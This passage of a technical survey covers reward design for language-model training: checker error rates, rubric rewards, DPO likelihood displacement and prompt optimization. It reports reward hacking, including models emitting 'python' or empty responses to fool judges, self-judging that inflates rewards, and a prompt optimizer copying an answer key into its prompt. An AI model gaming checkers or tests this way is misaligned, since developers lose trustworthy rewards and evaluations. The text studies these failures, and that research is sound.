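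*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports how well RLPR's average-probability reward agrees with human labels of correct and incorrect responses. Agreement is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. On general-subject questions, RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model trained as a verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. A checker with only two scores is at a disadvantage on this measure, because every correct answer it rejects ties with the wrong answers it rejects.

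The gain in training was much smaller than this comparison suggests. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% with RLPR, 52.6% with a rule-based reward and 52.0% with a verifier model. VeriFree averaged 49.4% when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same model, although Zhou and colleagues found it as good as a verifier model on Qwen3.

Averaging can also give too much credit. If the model is certain of nine tokens in a ten-token reference but gives almost no probability to the one digit that matters, the reward is still about 0.9. The average-probability reward didn't solve the problem of long answers either. On proofs, it also cut Llama's reasoning to about nine tokens.

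### Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Most RL on mathematics uses a program that extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. The program can reject a correct answer (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*).

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives in four common checkers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, then tested whether each checker accepted the rewritten answer as equal to the original. The acceptance rate ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

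Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of one checker's errors, and adding a full stop could get a correct answer marked wrong. Difficult mathematics caused few of the failures. One of the four checkers also systematically accepted some wrong answers because it tolerated a difference of 0.01%. It rejected answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000.

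Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as Xin's test, so its figures aren't error rates for real training. But false negatives are common in real training too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. They also report that rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where an answer is more likely to be a phrase than a number.

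Judge models handle varied wording better, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model wrongly rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges even approve responses that contain no answer, such as a single colon or a stock opening like "Thought process:". On a set of such inputs, the average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Prompt optimizers can exploit judges in similar ways.

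These tendencies have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of bad responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Checker programs can also accept wrong answers when they test something narrower than the real goal. An audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. In 28.5% of them, an attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

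### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A checker that makes random mistakes still gives higher rewards to correct answers on average. Let $r^{\ast}$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^{\ast}] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^{\ast}.$$

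If a checker rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones, correct responses get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the gap is zero and the model learns nothing.

Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But tolerance varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

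*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares random errors with errors a model can learn to cause. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can supply perfect rewards, and deliberately added faults to the checker.

One fault, which made the checker reject correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas, only slowed training. Once the model stopped using the marker, its rewards were accurate again, and it ended up performing about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

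Another fault, which made training collapse, was that the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", whether or not the sum was right. The model got 0.6% of the sums right with this checker, compared with 85.6% with a perfect one. The reward had reinforced a habit of writing Python-like code followed by a made-up output, which replaced the model's usual arithmetic instead of just adding the word to it.

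The same fault with the word "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. Training stalled once nearly every response earned full reward, since the reward no longer distinguished right sums from wrong ones.

The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. The checker made few false positive errors at first because "Python" was rare, but the rate rose as training made the word more common. Training also changes how often false negatives occur, but these are usually less harmful because a model that learns to avoid them often ends up writing correct answers in a form the checker can read. This can still have strange results, as when a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers written in English.

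Judges that developers use in practice can fail in the same way as these artificial checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe ten mathematics training runs that used a judge with a yes-or-no verdict and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Some false positives do little harm because the model can't reliably cause them. In one study, weak tests for certain programming problems raised the training reward by about eight points but left performance on new problems unchanged. False positives are much more dangerous when the model can learn a pattern that produces them on every problem than when they come from a gap in one problem's tests.

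A flexible criterion can also be reliable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checking program for each of many algebra statements, and the model being trained had to find counterexamples. Any valid counterexample counted, so no reference answer was needed. One of the researchers then independently judged 177 outputs. The programs had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The audit found no reward hacking. The programs test almost exactly what the researchers want, which is rarely possible for an essay or medical advice.

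### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions by scoring responses against a rubric written for each question. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A rubric reward becomes exact matching when its only criterion is that the answer equals the reference. In the experiments, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The judge, GPT-4o mini, either checked each criterion separately or read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The overall score worked better. OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards, described earlier, also combine separate judgments. Developers can also derive rubrics from comparisons between responses.

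The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In their most informative comparison, every method started from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge scores the response without a reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
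| RL, rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| RL, rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

The expert answers were most useful as a source of criteria. SFT, which trained the model to imitate them word for word, scored 20.4% on HealthBench, while RL with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target's form, because SFT trained the model on text by other authors and RL trained it on its own text. HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. The best rubric method improved on the judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

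Splitting a judgment into many small ones can also reduce the noise from the judge's errors. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three conditions gets a reward of 2/3 instead of zero. If the judge's errors on $K$ criteria are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. With ten criteria, this limit is a tenth of the maximum variance of a single yes-or-no verdict. But partial credit rewards incomplete responses, so checklists help when the gain in the judge's reliability outweighs this distortion of the goal.

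Dash and colleagues' checklist rewards raised scores on IFEval by up to 11.1 points. But when they used the model as its own judge without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model used the same parameters to write and judge responses, so training could raise the reward by making the judge output "yes" more often.

The choice of judge matters even when the judge is a separate model. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics and five different judges, and the results varied substantially between judges. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

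### Meeting the criteria without answering well

Rubric rewards can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these problems by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models that uses the same rubric. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, a weak judge became steadily less reliable during training on medical questions. Among the criteria it newly counted as met, the share not actually met rose from 39% to 65%.

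A stronger judge largely removed that trend, but judges that compared the responses without a rubric still preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that the gains in that study were mostly on criteria about completeness and the presence of certain content. A model can satisfy such criteria by adding material, even if the result is harder to read or contains new errors, and a better judge can't correct for problems that the rubric omits.

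A judge's biases can also dominate training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training increasingly raises the bias. The researchers added eight known biases to judges, one at a time. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but not the other two.

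A program that applies every criterion correctly can still pass a poor response if the criteria omit something important. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation that judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the five-number condition was added, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the condition but was rated 2.00.

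RL on such conditions makes the problem worse. The table shows averages for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the IFBench benchmark.

| Training | Conditions met | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| RL on the conditions alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| RL with a bounded likelihood bonus | 34.64% | 4.59 |

After RL on the conditions alone, quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already met them, so the need to meet harder conditions doesn't fully explain the decline.

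Yoon and colleagues explain the missing part of the reward with Bayes' rule. If $c$ stands for the added conditions,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is high when a response meets the conditions, and the second is high when the response is a plausible reply to the request. The checking program measures only the first. An obvious remedy is to reward the second as well, using the probability that the original model would give the same response to the request without the conditions.

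When the researchers tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned another shortcut, writing long, repetitive responses that are easy to predict, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. To prevent this, they measured the likelihood of two responses by the original model, one written with the conditions and one without, and gave the bonus only to responses whose likelihood fell between those two values.

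This kept quality at its original level but lost more than half of the gain in conditions met. On the same small model, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the share of conditions met only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for the bounded bonus.

### Choosing how strict a reward should be

When a task has one short answer, rejecting some good answers is usually safer than accepting some bad ones. One programming experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey kept $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ at 0.3 while changing the mix of random errors. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives and 20.8 with a clean reward. The difference between the two mixes is modest because the errors were random. False positives that the model can learn to exploit, as with "python", can destroy its ability to do the task.

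False negatives still hurt training. In one mathematics experiment, using a small model to recheck the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% and added only about 6% to the time per training step. The recheck recovers correct answers while keeping most of the strict checker's protection against false positives. But it can also accept wrong answers, and the study didn't report how many.

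When good responses can differ in almost every word, as in medical advice, an exact match would reject nearly all of them, so the trainer has to accept some risk from a looser criterion. Testing the judge on a fixed set of responses isn't enough to measure that risk, because the model's responses change during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead rescores the model's responses every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. The warning signs are a widening gap between the two judges' scores and a rising share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

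Gupta and Joshi describe models trained against judges that reason before giving a score. The models' responses fooled both these judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation. The evidence on all these remedies is also narrow, because of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

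## Preference learning from pairs of responses

Preference learning uses comparisons between responses, so nobody has to write down the criteria as they would for a rubric. Each comparison contains two exact texts, but the choice between them is meant to reflect a general standard. If a rater prefers a kind refusal to a curt one, the trainer wants the model to be kind elsewhere too and doesn't particularly care about that refusal's wording. Comparisons therefore lie between literal targets and behavioural criteria.

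### From a hidden score to a loss on two texts

The formula given earlier for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time.

Running RL on a reward model fitted in this way, usually with a KL penalty, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the same objective, which removes the need to sample responses during training. RL with a KL penalty aims at a reweighted copy of the starting model $p_0$, as shown earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

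$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

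$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

On models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at summarization and single-turn dialogue and was much simpler to run.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Two very different models then get the same loss:

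| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response rises | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.585 |
| Both responses fall | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.585 |

In the last row, nearly all the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling whatever happens to the chosen response, because the rejected response's log-probability has no lower limit. The chosen response's probability can't exceed 1, but cutting the rejected one's from 0.001 to 0.00001 widens the gap between their log-probabilities as much as making the chosen response a hundred times more likely.

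### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss allows both probabilities to fall, but that alone doesn't explain why they do. If every answer had its own logit, as in the Canberra example, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen answer would always gain probability. In a real model the answers share parameters, and researchers have repeatedly seen the chosen answers become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*.

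They trace it to the way a model scores tokens. At each position the model computes an internal vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If those two are similar, what they have in common cancels, and the remaining difference may point in an unrelated direction.

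In an invented example, the model should prefer "No", with vector (2, 1), to "Never", with vector (3, 0). The first number measures how negative a word is, so the difference between the vectors, (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), points away from negative words. Suppose the step adds half of this difference to the internal vector and leaves the words' own vectors fixed.

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
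|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +1.5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

"No" is now about eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, so the loss has improved, but the model usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The damage was worst when the two answers meant nearly the same thing.

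For longer responses, the similarity that matters is between the internal vectors the model computes while reading them. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. The researchers' measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

They sorted a standard preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two responses didn't predict the effect, so responses that look quite different can still cause displacement.

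### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses per request from each model and labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, using a reward model to break ties. Training on these pairs with DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and a 2B Gemma model's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

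For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" and "Never", and training on it moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. Pairs of two compliant answers caused a similar drop in refusals when the researchers trained on them separately. The researchers measured these rates on the training requests and found similar drops on new ones, so overfitting can't explain the result. A competing goal can't explain it either, since nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

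The most effective remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The selected pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer.

Another remedy is to add an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less than filtering did. The SFT term uses the exact text of the chosen response as its target, so in this case an exact target made training safer.

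Later work has mostly refined the explanation or changed the loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a "semantic spillover" between responses with related meanings as a possible cause of displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can flow to unwanted responses that were already likely, so the result depends heavily on the earlier SFT. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance to make the loss resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead treats pairs separately when the margin between the responses is small. It also notes that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely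 to go to wrong ones.

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and Razin and colleagues infer that in this setting the probability usually moves to responses about as good as the chosen ones.

### Stored pairs and fresh pairs

An early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), found that RLHF generalized better out of distribution than SFT but produced less varied outputs. The reduced variety fits RL's tendency, described earlier, to concentrate on answers that are already likely. But SFT and RLHF differ in both their loss function and the source of their text, so this result can't show which difference matters.

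Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss throughout (IPO, a close relative of DPO) and changed only where the pairs came from. Offline training used a stored dataset. Online training sampled new pairs from the current model, and a preference model trained on the same stored dataset chose the preferred response in each pair. A larger preference model took the place of human judges, both to label the stored data and to score the results.

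On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Variety.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This barely helped on most datasets, although in the original order the same pairs reproduce the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, so the text can be slightly out of date.
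- **Quality.** Offline training on pairs written by the best online model improved only slightly on the starting model.
- **Accuracy at telling good from bad.** Models trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, and models trained online did no better than chance. Yet the online models wrote better responses.
- **Size.** Larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

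Offline training worked better when the data was close to the starting model, with at least one response in each pair written by that model. A bigger difference in quality between the two responses didn't help by itself.

One exception to the pattern was a dataset of chatbot conversations, where the shuffled online pairs came much closer to online performance. When SFT on the winning response replaced IPO as the loss, online training still did better on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs did about as well as fresh ones.

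These were small models by current standards, and later work has tried to get some of the benefit of fresh pairs without the cost of sampling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from the fact that part of the DPO loss acts as a KL penalty when the pairs come from the current model. With stored pairs, this protection weakens as the model changes, and training can raise the probability of responses that nobody has rated. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by

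$$w = \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)},$$

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. In the earlier table, the weight would be 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the row where the chosen response rises and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in the row where both fall. A pair that the model has moved away from therefore has little further influence.

In a summarization test with a weak KL penalty, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept improving or held steady. On a dialogue dataset, the weighted version had a win rate of 74.0%, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO, but another modified loss scored higher on AlpacaEval (6.85% against 6.33%). Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, which seems right. The weights limit the damage from old pairs but don't add any judgments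 about the model's new responses.

### How the loss and the data cause failures together

The refusal experiment shows that off-policy text is not enough to explain displacement. The pairs that caused displacement were generated by the model itself, just before training. Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs written by various other models and labelled by people, and these caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

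Fixed wording isn't the main problem either, because online training also raises and lowers the probability of exact strings, and adding a literal target to the DPO loss stopped refusals from falling.

The loss allows displacement because it constrains only the gap between the two responses, and pairs of similar responses trigger displacement. A stored dataset then leaves the mistake uncorrected. Once a model trained on pairs of refusals starts to comply, fresh sampling would produce compliant answers for a judge to reject, but the stored pairs stay the same. That fresh sampling would help is an inference, because the refusal experiment sampled its pairs only once. It is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffled pairs were mostly worse than fresh ones under a loss on the gap, but about as good under SFT on the winning responses.

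Off-policy text is a better explanation for the general advantage of online training, though its effect also depends on the loss. A trainer who must use stored pairs can reduce the problem by choosing clearly different responses, including one from the starting model, and adding an SFT term.

### What a preference leaves out

Even with a perfect loss, comparisons can't establish how good responses are in absolute terms, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift doesn't affect the best model under a KL penalty. But absolute quality matters to a developer who wants a pass-or-fail standard, and a preference for one refusal over another doesn't establish whether both were acceptable.

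Giving each response a single score may also fail to describe people's choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and if each pair is equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the model to such data finds the preferences closest to the data, in KL divergence, among those that scores can express.

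They also show when the model is sure to fit, which is when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

This formula gives higher scores to any feature more common among winners than among losers. Suppose 60% of winners and 20% of losers are long, and the model can see only length. A long response scores ln 3, or about 1.1, and a short one scores ln 0.5, or about −0.7. The scores would be the same whether raters liked length itself or the accurate detail that longer responses happened to contain. As with the cheese preferences described earlier, more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which they liked, so the trainer needs pairs in which the longer response is less accurate.

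Judge models that compare responses have the same limitation. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a pairwise verdict merges every criterion into one comparison, whereas judging one criterion at a time shows which part of a response failed.

### Recovering criteria from comparisons

One way to find the missing criteria is to study a reward after training on it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) compares a model's responses at successive points in training. A language model proposes a plain-language objective that might explain the changes, and judge models score the responses on it. The search then continues with the examples that the current list of objectives explains worst. The resulting weighted lists captured more than 90% of the behaviour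 of popular open reward models. In a safety case study, the method exposed an unintended incentive to discuss illegal acts more freely. However, the method explains what a reward model favours, which may differ from what the raters had in mind.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, a method that looks for new criteria during training. It starts with a rubric written by people. At each step, it pairs responses from the current model with responses from an earlier version. A language model then lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. For a question about detecting carbon dioxide, the original rubric might reward any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Comparing two such answers can reveal that one also contains irrelevant chemistry.

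The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report win rates, and GPQA-Diamond reports accuracy.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
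| With criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs worked better than criteria drawn from single responses, which suggests that comparing responses helps a language model identify the qualities that matter. Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone. But the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The language model also selects which differences to reward without using human choices between the two responses, so the new criteria reflect its standards more than the raters'.

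Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, use recorded preferences and show that a judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with no rubric. They trained two 8B models as judges, had the base models write rubrics for them, and measured how often the judges picked the preferred response. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
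| Self-generated rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Rubrics from a 32B model | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-generated rubrics hurt one judge and slightly helped the other. On 300 hard examples, rubrics that GPT-5 rated as low quality cut the Tulu judge's accuracy from 50.3% to 39.6%, while rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised accuracy to 58.5%. Part of that difference comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 took into account how well each rubric separated the preferred response from the other.

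C2 uses the preferences to test the rubrics. For each comparison, a model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 keeps the one that moves the judge furthest towards the recorded choice and the one that moves it furthest away. It trains a rubric writer on these pairs with DPO and trains the judge to ignore rubrics it considers misleading. The method outperformed both judges that used no rubrics, and it needed no criteria written by people or larger models.

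The test still selects rubrics that predict the choice, whether or not they explain it. If longer responses are usually preferred, a rubric that rewards length can pass as easily as one that rewards accuracy.

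## Prompt optimization and memorized answers

Developers can use prompt search to improve a model's performance on a task without changing the model. The optimizer can still copy the answers to its training questions into the prompt in plain words, where an experimenter can find them, delete them and measure the effect.

### Proposing, scoring and selecting prompts

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early prompt optimization method called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A language model takes a few examples of a task, such as singular nouns paired with their plurals, and generates about 50 candidate instructions that could have produced them. APE tests each candidate on some of the training examples, drops the weakest, tests the rest on more examples and returns the instruction with the highest score.

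The researchers compared two scores, execution accuracy and log-probability. Execution accuracy checks for an exact match with the reference answer $A$, though on some tasks it ignores details such as list order. The log-probability score is $\log P(A \mid \rho, Q)$, where $\rho$ is the instruction and $Q$ is the question.

Execution accuracy and log-probability both use the reference answer, but they can rank instructions differently. Suppose one instruction gives the right answers to three questions probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Another gives them 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4, and gives a wrong answer to the third question a probability of 0.6. A model that always picks its most likely answer gets all three questions right with the first instruction and two with the second. But the second instruction has a higher average log-probability, −0.31 against −0.51. Across 24 tasks, execution accuracy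 predicted test accuracy better, so APE used it by default.

Scoring by exact text still produced one of APE's best-known prompts. The researchers collected correct worked solutions and searched for an opening phrase that made those exact solutions most likely. The best phrase began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 43.0% with this phrase, up from 40.7% with an earlier one. One sentence is too short to contain the solutions, so it could only make them more likely by encouraging a general way of working.

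Behavioural criteria caused problems even in this early work. When APE searched for prompts that made a model's answers more truthful, some of the best prompts led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but rarely helpful.

### Reflective prompt evolution

APE's optimizer reads a few examples and then relies on scores. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, also reads a record of what went wrong. It works on systems that may call a model several times, each time with a different prompt. GEPA splits the examples into a training set and a validation set, then repeats these steps:

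1. **Choose a prompt to improve.** GEPA finds the prompts that have the best score so far on at least one validation example. It removes any that another prompt outperforms overall without losing on a single example, then picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more examples.
2. **Run it.** The system attempts a small batch of training examples, and GEPA saves its reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
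3. **Collect feedback.** The scoring program returns a number and some text, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
4. **Rewrite.** A language model reads the prompt, the saved record and the feedback, then writes a new version.
5. **Test the new version.** If it scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

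GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score on six tasks from 45.2% to 54.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%, although GRPO did better on competition mathematics. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 rollouts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. Written feedback lets the optimizer learn a lot from a single failure, but the feedback can also contain reference answers, which the optimizer can copy.

### An answer key in the winning prompt

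Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, designed an experiment to separate copied answers from real improvement. They used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for planning and writing the report and one for research. Its reward was

$$R = g\,(0.25\,l + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,f + 0.15\,n).$$

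Here $g$ is 1 if the report gives the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms measure whether the cited links work ($l$), the pages are relevant ($r$), the pages support the claims ($f$) and the citations are numbered correctly ($n$).

The experiment used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. GEPA's best prompt raised the average test reward from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. The reward rose on 287 tasks and fell on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

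Some of the new text was general rules, such as giving the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. But nearly half of the winning prompt (52% of the planning part and 39% of the research part) was an answer key that listed training questions with their answers and source addresses, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts".

To find out whether the key helped, the researchers scored the original and optimized prompts on the training questions and on new questions about the same topics.

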